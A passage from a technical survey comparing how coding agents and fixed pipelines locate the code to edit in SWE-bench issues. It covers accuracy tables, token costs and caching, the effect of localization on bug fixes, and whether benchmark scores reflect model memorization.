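| SWERank | fixed pipeline | trained ranker and Qwen2.5-32B | 83.21% | 274 |
| SWE-Debate | debate between several agents | DeepSeek-V3 | 81.67% | 300 |
| SHERLOC | bounded search | DeepSeek-V3 | 79.67% | 300 |
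| BLAgent | bounded search | GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 300 |
| LocAgent | bounded search | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.74% | 274 |
| SHERLOC | bounded search | Qwen3-30B | 76.33% | 300 |
| SHERLOC | bounded search | DeepSeek-R1 | 75.78% | 300 |
| Agentless | fixed pipeline | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.63% | 274 |

One fixed pipeline ranks third, only 1.1 points behind SHERLOC's best result, and another ranks last. The gap between the two pipelines is wider than the gap between the best pipeline and the best bounded search, so the type of design alone is a poor predictor of accuracy.

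It is unclear whether SHERLOC or SWERank ranks the right file first more often. SWERank did so on 228 of 274 issues, but its score on the full set could be anywhere from 76.0% to 84.7%, depending on how it did on the 26 missing issues. If SWERank did as well on those as on the rest, SHERLOC would lead by about three issues, and SHERLOC's score varies by about two issues between runs.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, LocAgent ranked the right file first on 77.74% of issues. The paper's abstract reports file-level accuracy of up to 92.7%, which would be the highest result here, but that figure comes from a fine-tuned Qwen model and almost certainly counts an issue as correct if the right file appears anywhere in a longer list.

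SHERLOC's score depends heavily on the model. With the same prompts and tools, it ranges from 75.78% to 84.33%, a wider range than the gap between BLAgent's best result and SWE-Debate's. Model size doesn't explain the variation, since DeepSeek-R1 has more than 20 times as many parameters as Qwen3-30B but scores slightly lower. ContextBench reports a similar result for agents. When Li and colleagues ran mini-SWE-agent with different models, file recall ranged from 0.587 with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.720 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That range is about as wide as the one across all five systems with GPT-5.

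Using the same model in both systems can even reverse their ranking. SHERLOC's best score is 2.7 points above SWE-Debate's, but SWE-Debate is 2 points ahead when both use DeepSeek-V3. However, they may have used different releases of the model, and SHERLOC's score with it varies by about 2 points between runs. So there is no good evidence that either search is better.

SWERank compares most closely with SHERLOC using Qwen3-30B, because both use models of roughly 30 billion parameters. SWERank is 7 points ahead, the best result for a fixed pipeline in these comparisons. But SWERank trained its models to match issues with code, while SHERLOC used a general model without further training. SWERank's lead could come from the training, the fixed ranking steps or both.

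Trained systems don't always lead, though. On SWE-bench Verified, Tamoyan and colleagues compare SHERLOC with ToolTrain-32B, a search agent trained with reinforcement learning. ToolTrain-32B has a recall@1 of 68.03%, while SHERLOC reaches 75.07% using a model of about the same size without additional training. But the two systems start from different models, so this comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effects of the model or the search design either.

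## What each design costs

When two designs find the right code about equally often, the cheaper one is the better choice. Most of the money goes to tokens, so the cost depends mainly on how much text the model reads and writes.

A fixed pipeline sends a known set of prompts in a fixed number of steps, but its cost still varies with the size of the project and the amount of code it selects. An agent's cost is harder to predict because the model determines the number of turns, and each turn usually costs more than the last.

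### Why long searches are expensive

An agent's scaffold resends the whole record on every turn. Suppose the starting prompt has *P* tokens and each turn adds *d* tokens of commands and output. The first turn sends *P* tokens, the second sends *P* + *d*, the third sends *P* + 2*d*, and so on. Over *T* turns, the total is

input tokens = *T*·*P* + *d*·*T*(*T* − 1)/2

With *P* = 5,000 and *d* = 2,000, a search of 20 turns sends 100,000 + 380,000 = 480,000 tokens, and a search of 10 turns sends 50,000 + 90,000 = 140,000. Halving the number of turns cuts the input by 71% because the history part of the formula grows with roughly the square of the number of turns.

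Real agents show a similar pattern. Tamoyan and colleagues ran the model MiniMax-M2.5 in two agent frameworks and measured the turns and tokens it used before its first edit. It used 11.3 turns and 116,300 tokens in SWE-agent, and 22.1 turns and 428,300 tokens in OpenHands, about twice as many turns and nearly four times as many tokens.

The formula also means that a few long runs can make up most of the bill. If every search takes 20 turns, the average input is 480,000 tokens. If half take 10 turns and half take 30, the average is still 20 turns, but the average input rises to 580,000 tokens. Failed runs tend to be longer, which strengthens the case for a turn limit.

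Fewer turns don't always lower the cost. In the test by Bhola and colleagues, the index saved SuperCoder several turns but hardly changed its cost, possibly because the index returned more text per turn.

### How caching changes the bill

An agent mostly resends text that the provider's servers processed on the previous turn. With prompt caching, the provider stores the results of that processing and charges less when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text.

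In the 20-turn example, the starting prompt and 19 additions of 2,000 tokens account for 43,000 of the 480,000 tokens. The other 437,000 are repeats. If a provider charged a tenth of the normal price for repeats and nothing extra for storing them, the search would cost as much as 86,700 tokens at full price, a saving of 82%. The 10-turn search would cost as much as 34,700, a saving of 75%. The longer search would be 2.5 times as expensive as the shorter one, compared with 3.4 times without caching.

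Caching only works if the scaffold leaves earlier text unchanged. SHERLOC, for example, truncates old tool outputs to send fewer tokens, but the provider then has to reprocess everything after the first change at full price.

Caching saves less for a pipeline like Agentless than for an agent, because the pipeline's main steps send different material: a file tree, then skeletons, then code. Where caching is available, raw token counts therefore overstate how much more an agent costs than a pipeline.

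### Whole runs in 2024

Xia and colleagues compared the cost of complete runs on SWE-bench Lite, including repair and testing. They took the other systems' figures from the developers' papers or the public leaderboard. The three systems below all used GPT-4o. The last column is the cost of attempting all 300 issues divided by the number fixed, so it includes the money spent on failed attempts.

| System | Design | Cost per issue | Tokens per issue | Issues resolved | Cost per fixed issue |
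|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moatless | agent | $0.14 | not reported | 74 (24.67%) | $0.57 |
| Agentless | fixed pipeline | $0.70 | 78,166 | 96 (32.00%) | $2.19 |
| SWE-agent | agent | $2.53 | 498,346 | 55 (18.33%) | $13.80 |

These results are out of date, but they explain why pipelines got a reputation for being cheap. SWE-agent was the best-known open agent, and each of its fixes cost more than six times as much as one from Agentless.

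An agent doesn't have to be expensive. Moatless cost $0.14 per issue, a fifth as much as Agentless, and its patches edited the right file slightly more often (on 73.0% of issues, compared with 69.7%). If its average price per token was the same as SWE-agent's, $0.14 would buy about 28,000 tokens, or only three or four turns with the values in the earlier example. But Moatless fixed 22 fewer issues than Agentless, so the pipeline was still the better choice for fixing as many issues as possible.

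SWE-agent used 6.4 times as many tokens as Agentless but cost only 3.6 times as much, probably because providers usually charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. An agent mostly rereads its own history, whereas Agentless writes forty candidate patches and forty candidate tests for each issue.

A low price per attempt can also be misleading. The simple retrieval baseline with GPT-4 cost $0.13 per issue, a cent less than Moatless, but it fixed only eight issues, so each fix cost $4.88.

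### How much of the bill is for search

Agentless spends relatively little on finding the code to edit. Its three search steps, including sampling four sets of edit locations, cost $0.15 per issue, about a fifth of the $0.70 total. Writing the patches costs $0.29, and nearly all of the remaining $0.26 goes to tests meant to reproduce the bug.

These reproduction tests raised the number of fixes from 81 to 96. They cost $0.25 per issue, or about $5 for each extra fix. Using four sampled sets of locations instead of one greedy set was cheaper per extra fix, at about $3. It raised the number of fixes from 88 to 96 and added about $0.08 per issue.

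The whole-run comparison is therefore weak evidence about the cost of search. Even if localization were free, Agentless would cost $0.55 per issue, nearly four times as much as a complete Moatless run.

The best measurements for agents come from Tamoyan and colleagues, who found that agents take 48% of their turns and use more than 320,000 tokens per issue before making their first edit. Their detailed results for ten combinations of model and framework give a higher average of about 476,000 tokens. Qwen3-Coder-Next accounts for much of this average, using over a million tokens before its first edit in both frameworks. In SWE-agent, it used almost 16 times as many as Qwen3-Coder-30B on the same issues.

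The period before the first edit takes about half of the turns but, in the detailed results, only about 30% of all tokens. The formula gives a similar share because early turns have less history to resend. With the example's values, the first 20 turns of a 40-turn run use 27% of the input.

This 30% is only a rough measure of search. It covers everything the agent does before its first code edit, which can include looking up the project's version, reading existing tests and writing a script to reproduce the bug, and it leaves out any searching after that edit.

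The share of tokens used before the first edit varies from 7% to 53% between combinations of model and agent, and a low share doesn't necessarily save money. For MiniMax-M2.5, the share was only 7% in SWE-agent and 27% in OpenHands, but complete runs used almost the same number of tokens, 1.56 million and 1.59 million. SWE-agent seems to have moved the work to later in the run instead of avoiding it.

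#### A short search with a lot of reasoning

SHERLOC's searches are much shorter. With Qwen3-235B, they use an average of 28,600 tokens on Verified issues. Harder issues take more tokens, but the range is narrow, from 21,300 on easy issues to 35,100 on hard ones.

SHERLOC's cost advantage over agents that use hundreds of thousands of tokens is smaller than the difference in token counts, because the model writes a larger share of SHERLOC's tokens, and written tokens cost more than read ones. It writes 19,500 tokens, mostly as reasoning, while the agents wrote 1,300 to 5,600 before their first edit. If a written token costs five times as much as a read one, SHERLOC's search would cost as much as reading 106,500 tokens. The cheapest agent search in the study, by Qwen3-Coder-30B in SWE-agent, would cost almost the same, at 107,000. Caching would reduce the agent's cost more than SHERLOC's.

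The models also have different prices, so token counts don't give the actual bills. Tamoyan and colleagues ran SHERLOC on their own hardware, where each search took about 0.21 GPU-hours. SHERLOC would still be far cheaper than most of the agent searches they measured, but the saving in money is probably smaller than the saving in tokens.

### What newer models changed

Huynh and colleagues compare XAgent, their system that finds faults by running code, with other systems on Lite. They counted tokens again from published records of each system's runs, but took the other systems' dollar costs from the original papers. The last column is calculated as before.

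| System | Model | Cost per issue | Tokens per issue | Issues resolved | Cost per fixed issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGCompass | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.20 | not reported | 46.0% | $0.43 |
| SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | $1.18 | 379,300 | 56.7% | $2.08 |
| XAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | $1.56 | 426,500 | 62.0% | $2.52 |
| ExpeRepair | Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini | $2.49 | 713,300 | 60.3% | $4.13 |
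| OrcaLoca | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $1.77 | not reported | 41.0% | $4.32 |

The most important change is in SWE-agent, whose cost per fix fell from $13.80 with GPT-4o to $2.08 with Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. The cost per attempt fell by about half, but most of the improvement came from fixing three times as many issues. SWE-agent's fixes now cost about as much as Agentless's did in 2024. A newer model would probably lower Agentless's cost per fix too, but Huynh and colleagues didn't test this, so the figures don't show that the agent is now cheaper than the pipeline.

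XAgent costs 37% less per issue than ExpeRepair, the previous leader in the comparison, but more than SWE-agent. The extra cost over SWE-agent comes from additional tests, which check whether a patch works beyond the exact case in the issue. These tests cost more than XAgent's execution-based search saves. Adding that search to a plain agent modelled on SWE-agent reduced token use by 13%. Across the 300 issues, XAgent fixes 16 more than SWE-agent for about $114 more, or roughly $7 per extra fix.

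KGCompass, which searches a graph of the repository, costs very little to run, which again shows how much price varies between designs. It used an older model than SWE-agent and fixed fewer issues, so its cost per fix may partly reflect that it solved only the easier ones.

#### A cost table with the wrong model

Liu and colleagues report that IssueExec, which uses existing tests to narrow the search, costs $0.94 per issue with GPT-4o. They list higher costs for three agents using the same model: OpenHands at $1.14, SWE-agent at $1.62 and OrcaLoca at $1.77.

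These three figures almost certainly come from runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Xia and colleagues had already published $1.14 for OpenHands (under its old name, OpenDevin) and $1.62 for SWE-agent, both with that model. The OrcaLoca figure matches the one Huynh and colleagues list, also with that model. So IssueExec's claimed average saving of 35% over agents comes from comparing runs on different models.

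The error can also understate IssueExec's savings. SWE-agent's published cost with GPT-4o was $2.53, which would make IssueExec 63% cheaper rather than the 42% Liu and colleagues claim.

The comparison with Agentless seems sound, because Xia and colleagues measured its $0.70 cost with GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues replaced Agentless's search with IssueExec and kept the rest of the pipeline. This cost $0.24 more per issue and produced 17 more fixes, or about $4.24 for each extra fix. That price excludes running a project's tests in advance to record which code they use. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this can be expensive for very large systems, though a project could spread the cost over many issues.

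### Letting a cheaper model explore

If an agent spends much of its budget looking for code, a developer could use a cheap model for the search and an expensive one only for writing the patch. Al Awad and Ivanov (2026), in *Cost-Effective Repository Exploration for Agentic Issue Localization*, tested how much accuracy this loses.

Five open models each had to rank the files that an issue's fix would change. They could use only read-only shell commands, such as `ls`, `grep` and `cat`, and each search had a ten-minute limit. One test set had 499 Verified issues. The other had 500 issues from 153 other projects. Those projects are smaller on average, but their fixes touch more files.

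The table shows how often a gold file was among the first three (Hit@3) on Verified, with savings relative to GLM-4.7-Flash, the most accurate of the five:

| Model | Average steps | Tokens per issue | Hit@3 | Tokens saved | Cost saved at API prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 27.0 | 233,294 | 77.6% | – | – |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 8.3 | 27,116 | 73.2% | 88.4% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 4.8 | 11,123 | 69.3% | 95.2% | 80.8% |
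| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.3 | 26,640 | 67.7% | 88.6% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 14,976 | 64.5% | 93.6% | 92.2% |

Across both test sets, four models reached 78% to 94% of GLM's Hit@3 with 84% to 95% fewer tokens. They used fewer tokens mainly because they stopped much sooner. GLM took about three times as many steps as Qwen3-Coder-30B, used almost nine times as many tokens, and found a gold file on 22 more of the 499 issues.

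The savings in money vary more, from 9% to 92% at the prices Al Awad and Ivanov recorded in June 2026. A smaller or less accurate model isn't necessarily cheap. Qwen3-Coder-30B saved 84% of the tokens on the second test set but only 9% of the cost, because its average token cost nearly six times as much as GLM's.

The comparison may also overstate the practical savings. GLM-4.7-Flash is the reference only because it was the best of these five. SHERLOC, using a larger model, ranked a gold file first on about 88% of Verified issues with an eighth of GLM's tokens. GLM also gave no valid answer on 6.6% of Verified issues, mostly because it ran out of time, and these count as misses. Its high token use is therefore partly due to inefficient search.

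The accuracy losses are clearer on the second test set than on Verified. Verified covers only 12 projects, so the Hit@3 gap there between GLM and Qwen3-Coder-30B could be due to chance once the analysis accounts for similarities among issues from the same project.

#### When a missed file costs more than the search

Al Awad and Ivanov didn't test repairs, so it isn't known how many fixes a cheaper explorer would lose. They point out that a repair model can recover from a bad list of files if it can still search the repository, but not if it can see only the listed files.

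By a rough calculation, the savings in the stricter case may not be worth the lost fixes. Suppose search accounts for 30% of the cost of a $1.18 SWE-agent run, or about $0.35, and a cheaper model reduces that to zero. That would save $35 per 100 issues. If the number of fixes fell by 6%, in line with the smallest loss in Hit@3, SWE-agent would fix about three fewer of those issues. The saving would be roughly $10 per lost fix, which is probably less than the cost of a developer's time to fix the same bug.

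## Does better localization fix more bugs

Better search fixes more bugs only when an agent fails because it didn't find the right code, which is probably a minority of failures. The three agents that Majgaonkar and colleagues studied missed a gold file and failed in 14% to 17% of all their runs on Verified. Even if perfect file search had rescued all of those runs, resolve rates would have risen by at most 17 points. In a comparison of five systems running on GPT-5, Agentless found about half as much of the needed code at block level as mini-SWE-agent, but fixed only ten fewer of the 500 issues.

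According to Jarmak, research on coding agents shows that improving one part of a system often doesn't improve the final result. Testing whether better search leads to more fixed bugs means changing only the location information that a model gets.

### Giving SHERLOC's findings to other agents

Tamoyan and colleagues gave a separate repair agent SHERLOC's locations and diagnosis for each of the 500 Verified issues. They tested five models in two frameworks, SWE-agent and OpenHands. As a control, they gave the agents SHERLOC's output for a different, randomly chosen issue. They also had GPT-5.2 write findings after reading the developers' fix, which gives a rough upper limit.

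The table shows resolve rates in percent.

| Model | Framework | No findings | Another issue's findings | SHERLOC's findings | Findings written from the gold patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | SWE-agent | 44.7 | 40.2 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | OpenHands | 49.4 | 40.2 | 53.0 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | SWE-agent | 45.2 | 43.2 | 53.2 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | OpenHands | 44.6 | 39.2 | 53.2 | 68.4 |
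| Qwen3-Next-80B | SWE-agent | 38.8 | 33.8 | 49.4 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | OpenHands | 38.6 | 39.2 | 50.4 | 68.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | SWE-agent | 74.4 | 61.0 | 70.4 | 89.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | OpenHands | 72.2 | 64.0 | 67.2 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | SWE-agent | 63.0 | 58.6 | 63.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | OpenHands | 61.6 | 57.8 | 62.6 | 82.6 |

SHERLOC's findings raised the resolve rate by an average of 4.39 points. The paper's abstract reports 5.95 points, which comes from taking the better of two variants in each setting. One variant is the SHERLOC column above. For the other, GPT-5.2 read the developers' fix and graded each finding from 1 to 5. If the average grade was at least 4, this variant counted the result of the run with the finding, and otherwise it counted the result of the run without it. The 4.39 figure is the better estimate because nobody can apply that filter to a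 bug that developers haven't fixed yet, and picking the better of two noisy results each time pushes the average up.

Tamoyan and colleagues built a filter that doesn't need the fix. GPT-5.2 compares each finding with those from five more SHERLOC runs on the same issue and rates how trustworthy it is. The filter accepted 281 findings, and 79% of those also got a high grade from the judge that saw the fix. But the filter needs six searches per issue instead of one, and the team didn't test whether it leads to more repairs.

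#### Who gains and who loses

The three weaker models got nearly all the benefit, with gains of 3.6 to 11.8 points. Five of their six gains were still statistically significant after a correction for testing ten settings.

Some of this gain may have come from giving the agent a head start on the search, which helped it finish, rather than from steering it away from the wrong files. In OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-Next often ended without submitting a patch. With SHERLOC's findings, the share of issues where this happened fell from 26.6% to 16.2%, or by about 52 issues, and the number of fixes rose by 43.

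Qwen3-Coder-480B gained almost nothing, and MiniMax-M2.5, the strongest of the five, lost 4 to 5 points. Only its loss in OpenHands was statistically significant after the correction. MiniMax-M2.5 could already fix more than 70% of the issues, so there were fewer left for good findings to help with and more that bad findings could cause it to miss. For example, SHERLOC placed a bug in Django's handling of nested queries in `lookups.py` and proposed a change there, but the developers had fixed it in `sql/query.py`.

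In the control, findings from another issue lowered the resolve rate in nine of the ten settings. The average loss across all ten was 5.5 points, and MiniMax-M2.5 in SWE-agent lost 13.4. This average loss is larger than the average gain from the right findings, although Tamoyan and colleagues describe the control as close to the baseline. A model should be able to tell from one look at the file that a note about an unrelated bug is useless, so this is more evidence for Xia and colleagues' 2024 concern that models rely too much on what they read.

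#### Is it the location or the diagnosis?

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from knowing where to edit, because every finding also includes a proposed cause and fix. Tamoyan and colleagues removed parts of the text for Qwen3-Coder-30B in SWE-agent but always kept the locations. The gain was 9.3 points with the full finding, 6.5 with the locations and the idea for a fix, and 6.1 with the locations and an explanation of them and the root cause. The last two results differ by two issues. The researchers didn't test the locations alone, which would have measured the effect of knowing where to edit.

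The findings that GPT-5.2 wrote from the gold patch have the same problem. They raised the average resolve rate from 53% to 77%, far more than SHERLOC did, but GPT-5.2 had read the fix and could describe it. The 77% is therefore an upper bound for diagnosis and location combined.

Tamoyan and colleagues also tested a weaker searcher, SHERLOC with Qwen3-30B, which ranks a gold file first on 78.6% of Verified issues, compared with 88.4% for the Qwen3-235B version used above. They gave its findings to two of the repair models in both frameworks. Over those four settings, the weaker findings lowered the resolve rate by 0.8 points on average, while the stronger ones had raised it by 7.4. The smaller model probably also wrote worse diagnoses, so file accuracy may not explain the whole difference.

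#### Savings even without more fixes

Findings also shorten the agent's own search, and do so more consistently than they increase repairs. Tokens used before the first edit fell in all ten settings, by 36.7% on average, and total tokens fell by 23.1%. The 36.7% seems to include SHERLOC's own tokens, because the published figures produce that average only when those tokens are counted.

The largest saving was for Qwen3-Coder-480B in SWE-agent, where tokens before the first edit fell from 188,900 to 64,600 while the resolve rate stayed at 63.0%. Even the weaker findings saved 24.5% of tokens before the first edit, though only 7.5% of total tokens. For a strong agent, then, a separate search step mostly saves money, and with MiniMax-M2.5 it also led to fewer fixes.

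### Finding the right lines

An agent given the right file still has to find the lines to edit. Tamoyan and colleagues looked at the 371 issues for which SHERLOC identified exactly the right files. The repair agents fixed 82.5% of the 144 issues where SHERLOC's line ranges contained everything the developers edited, and 59.9% of the 227 where the ranges missed at least one edited block. The gap was at least 18.8 percentage points for every model in both frameworks.

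This is only a correlation, so it is weaker evidence for precise localization than it looks. The two groups contain different bugs. A one-line fix is easier to cover completely, and easier to get right, than five scattered edits. A clearly written issue helps with both the search and the patch. Better coverage could therefore correlate with more repairs even if the agents ignored the line ranges.

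Another split in the same paper shows how large this effect can be. Tamoyan and colleagues divided the issues by the grade GPT-5.2 had given SHERLOC's finding. An agent that saw none of the findings fixed 74.8% of the issues in the group with better grades and 38.5% in the other. Since this 36-point gap appeared without any help from SHERLOC, a 23-point gap between easy and hard line ranges doesn't show that the ranges had any effect. A proper test would give the same agent complete and incomplete ranges for the same bug.

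The claim that findings help most on bugs that span several files is also weakly supported. On the 71 such issues in Verified, the resolve rate rose from 26.8% to 32.4%, a gain of four issues.

### Hiding part of the code

Zhang and colleagues came closer to a proper test in their SWE-Explore study, because they varied the code that a repair model could see for the same issue. According to The Decoder, the model saw 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the reference regions, which are the parts of the code that successful agents had read. The researchers added irrelevant code in some runs and used two repair models, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

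On the easier issues, most repairs failed when the model was given less than half of the regions, and the success rate rose sharply as that share increased from 50% to 75%. On the harder issues, providing more of the regions made much less difference, presumably because the models couldn't fix many of those bugs anyway.

The position of the jump helps show whether fixes need all of the reference regions. If a fix needed two particular regions and regions were hidden at random, the model would see both about 25% of the time with half of the regions visible, 56% with three quarters visible, and always with all of them visible. The largest rise would then come at the last step, from 75% to 100% of regions visible. A jump before that step suggests that many fixes can do without some of the reference regions. This fits the earlier suspicion that a reference made from what agents read contains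 a fair amount of unneeded code.

Irrelevant code did little harm once the important regions were visible, which weakens one reason for building a pipeline that narrows to the smallest possible context. The earlier results with Claude 2 and GPT-4o supported that approach, but with GPT-5.4, leaving out a needed region does more harm than including irrelevant code.

The Decoder recommends that future systems "filter less, read more". That is reasonable for a repair model that can't look anything up, as in this experiment and in Agentless. An agent that starts with half of the regions can open the rest itself, so the missing regions would probably add a few turns rather than prevent the fix.

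*CORE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for code search, includes runs in which mini-SWE-agent can read only the files that annotators listed for an issue. The paper warns that this restriction can also interfere with testing, so the resolve rate may fall even when the list contains everything useful. Any experiment that hides files from an agent while it works has this problem.

### Perfect localization with different views of the code

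In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, Sam-Bodden (2026) removed search from the experiment. A script took the correct files from the gold patch, and the experiment varied only how the prompt displayed them. Researchers call this an oracle because the system gets an answer it would normally have to find.

The test used 70 of the 71 Verified issues whose fixes change several files, leaving out one whose official fix fails its own tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a single patch for each issue without running any code. It could retry, at most twice, only if its edits didn't match the file's text.

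| Code in the prompt | Average tokens | Issues fixed, out of 70 | Tokens per fixed issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| the complete files | 25,426 | 19 (27.1%) | 93,700 |
| the edited code, plus skeletons of the rest | 8,629 | 23 (32.9%) | 26,300 |
| the edited code only | 6,876 | 25 (35.7%) | 19,300 |

The two shorter versions also kept code outside functions, such as imports, so that every edit in the gold patch could be made in all three versions.

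Even with perfect localization, Claude failed to fix about two thirds of these bugs. An agent that could run tests would probably do better, and bugs that span several files are harder than average. But no search design could have prevented these failures, because the model was already given the right code.

Adding skeletons of the surrounding code didn't help, although Sam-Bodden had predicted before collecting any data that it would. The version with skeletons fixed two fewer issues than the version without them, a difference well within chance (*p* = 0.75).

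Unlike complete files, the two shorter versions indicate where to edit, because they show in full the functions that the developers changed. Comparing complete files with edited code therefore comes close to testing what perfect function-level search adds once the right files have been found. The edited-code version fixed seven issues that the complete-files version didn't and missed one that it did, a net gain of six that falls just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). The shorter prompt could also have helped by removing distractions. Either way, finer localization seems to increase the number of repairs modestly, and its clearest benefit is that each fix used about a fifth as many context tokens.

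Small gaps need careful interpretation because repeating the same experiment can change the result. Sam-Bodden reran the edited-code version with identical prompts and the temperature at zero. The second run fixed 23 of the 70 issues instead of 25, and the outcome changed on six. Most experiments in this field are single runs, and many of the differences discussed in the papers are no larger than the gap between these two runs.

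#### Does less code help or hurt?

Sam-Bodden's results seem to favour the smallest context, while Zhang and colleagues found that missing code does the most damage. These results are compatible because the two studies removed different code. Sam-Bodden always kept the code that needed editing and removed the rest of the file. Zhang and colleagues hid regions that successful agents had read, which must often have included the faulty code. A model has to see a function to repair it, but it may need little other context.

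A small context therefore works well if the search has found every place to edit, but in a pipeline there is no way to confirm this in advance. In Agentless's own test with GPT-4o, all three narrowing steps kept the gold location on only about half of the Lite issues. A newer pipeline might do better if it stopped narrowing after choosing the files. Complete files averaged about 25,000 tokens in Sam-Bodden's test, and Claude could handle them with little or no drop in the number of bugs it fixed.

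Neither experiment isolates the effect of gold context outside the edited code. In the Django example, `get_lookup` is defined in a file that the fix doesn't touch, so none of Sam-Bodden's three versions would have included it. A follow-up comes closest to testing this. It added a short outline, 215 tokens on average, of the calls that the edited functions make. Claude fixed 26 issues with the outline and 23 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The projects are also famous, so Claude may already know much of the surrounding code.

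#### Summaries for finding, source code for fixing

In tests by Caumartin and colleagues, short descriptions of files helped the model find the right ones, but such descriptions are a poor basis for editing. Sam-Bodden wrote three questions about the behaviour of each of 15 classes from three Python projects, based on the classes' tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 27 of the 45 questions correctly when given the source code, but only four when given a prose summary.

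It made no difference whether Claude itself or a model with only 3 billion parameters wrote the summary. Class and method headers with their documentation did about as badly, at six out of 45. A pipeline can therefore use summaries or skeletons to decide where to look, as Agentless does, as long as it reads the real code before writing the patch.

### Loading the code instead of searching for it

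If extra code does so little harm, a designer might skip the search and put as much of the repository as possible into the prompt. Models now accept very long prompts, and if the whole repository fit, no relevant file would be left out.

The average SWE-bench project has 438,000 lines, or more than four million tokens at roughly ten tokens per line, so even a million-token prompt would hold less than a quarter of it. A system would still need some search to choose which code to include, but that search could be much less precise.

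Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, tested bug fixing on 100 Verified issues when the search missed none of the files in the gold patch. They filled a 64,000-token prompt with code that BM25 had ranked highly and added every file that the developers had changed. The model still had to pick out the faulty code and write the patch in one attempt.

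GPT-5-nano fixed none of the 100 issues, although it had fixed 31% of a same-sized sample when run as an agent in mini-SWE-agent. Qwen3-Coder-30B fixed 7% from the long prompt. Raju and colleagues don't report an agent result for that model, but in the SHERLOC experiment it fixed 44.7% of Verified issues in SWE-agent without being given any findings.

Raju and colleagues conclude that agents do well because they split a problem into short steps, rather than because they can reason over a lot of code at once. They found that successful agent conversations with DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 8,500 tokens and failed ones about 15,600. The failed conversations may be longer only because the bugs were harder, as with the long failed runs described earlier.

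The zero for GPT-5-nano probably reflects its ability to write patches as much as its ability to read code. Many of its patches had the wrong line numbers or named files that don't exist. Models in this test had to write a diff, a strict format in which one wrong line count can make the whole patch unusable. In Sam-Bodden's early testing, seven of nine diffs written by a model also failed to apply. He then had the model quote the old code and write its replacement, and used a script to produce the diff. After that, only one or two patches in each version came out empty. An agent in mini-SWE-agent avoids most of these problems because it edits the files directly and can see when an edit fails.

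Both models in the long-prompt test are also small, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Raju and colleagues mention one better score on a similar benchmark, 22% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that model dates from 2025. A stronger model with a more forgiving way to submit edits might fix far more bugs from a long prompt. It would still read 64,000 tokens per attempt, about nine times as many as Claude needed when given only the code to edit.

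## Do the scores measure search or familiarity

Almost all the scores so far come from public issues in well-known Python projects. A system can sometimes find the right file in these projects with little searching, because the issue text names it or the model remembers the project from training. The model would have little such memory of a private codebase, so the comparison between pipelines and agents could change there if one design relies on memory more than the other.

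### Hints in the issue

Xia and colleagues read all 300 Lite issues and classified them by what they reveal about where to edit. An issue could state the location in plain words, show it in a stack trace, contain keywords worth searching for, or give no clue. About half of the issues reveal the file, but fewer than 10% reveal the exact lines. django-12858 would probably count as a keyword case because of its error code.

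The exact patch also appears in 13 issues (4.3%), and another 29 (9.7%) describe every step of the fix. A further 15 are misleading because they propose a different solution from the one the developers used. Xia and colleagues removed the issues that contained the patch, were misleading or lacked essential information. On the remaining 249, Agentless's resolve rate rose slightly, from 32.0% to 33.7%, and it stayed in ninth place, so the issues containing the exact patch don't explain how it ranked against agents.

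Clues about location may matter more. Every group of systems did worst on issues that gave no such clues. Agentless did about as well as the leading closed-source systems when the issue gave some clue, but the closed-source agents did better when it gave none. Xia and colleagues concede that agents have an advantage here and attribute it to the agents' more complex search tools.

That explanation is plausible, since a pipeline that starts from file names has little information to use when the issue offers no clue. But the comparison is weak evidence for it. Of the eight closed-source systems that beat Agentless on Lite, five don't disclose their model, and a sixth, CodeStory Aide, combines GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most closed-source developers published only their final patches, so outsiders can't check how their systems searched. One closed-source system, Isoform, is built on an early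 version of Agentless, so the two groups overlap. The test also counted repaired bugs, so better patch writing could explain some of the gap.

For an agent that can search, a file path in the issue seems to add little. Tamoyan and colleagues hid all file and module paths in the Verified issues but let SHERLOC keep its tools. Its recall@1 fell from 81.27% to 79.96%, a drop about the size of its normal variation between runs.

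Hints about the bug itself may help more with the repair. Among 61 issues that models fixed, *BenchChecker* (2026) counts 35 that describe a specific case triggering the bug and 49 that needed changes to only one file. Among 25 issues that models failed to fix, none suggested a solution and 15 needed changes to more than one file. These samples are small, and the failures may have come more from the need to change multiple files than from the missing hints.

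### A list of file names may reward memory

Memory may especially affect Agentless's first step, because the model picks files by name before it sees any code. For django-12858, a model that remembers where Django defines its error codes can pick `base.py` from the list. If a company's private framework had the same bug, with an error code like INV-204 in a file called `core2.py`, the model could infer almost nothing from the file names. An agent could find the file immediately by searching for the error code, and Agentless's vector search might find it too.

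This is an inference, because none of the studies described here runs a names-first pipeline on the same issues with and without familiar names. They do show how much a model can find from memory.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models only a project's name and the issue text, and asked each model for the exact path of one file that the developers changed. They also separately scored the issues that contain no file path or import statement.

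The table averages the ten models' scores, as shown in the paper's charts.

| Issues | All issues | Issues without a path or import |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500) | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| other SWE-bench issues (200) | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| newer issues from the same projects (217) | 50.0% | 39.0% |
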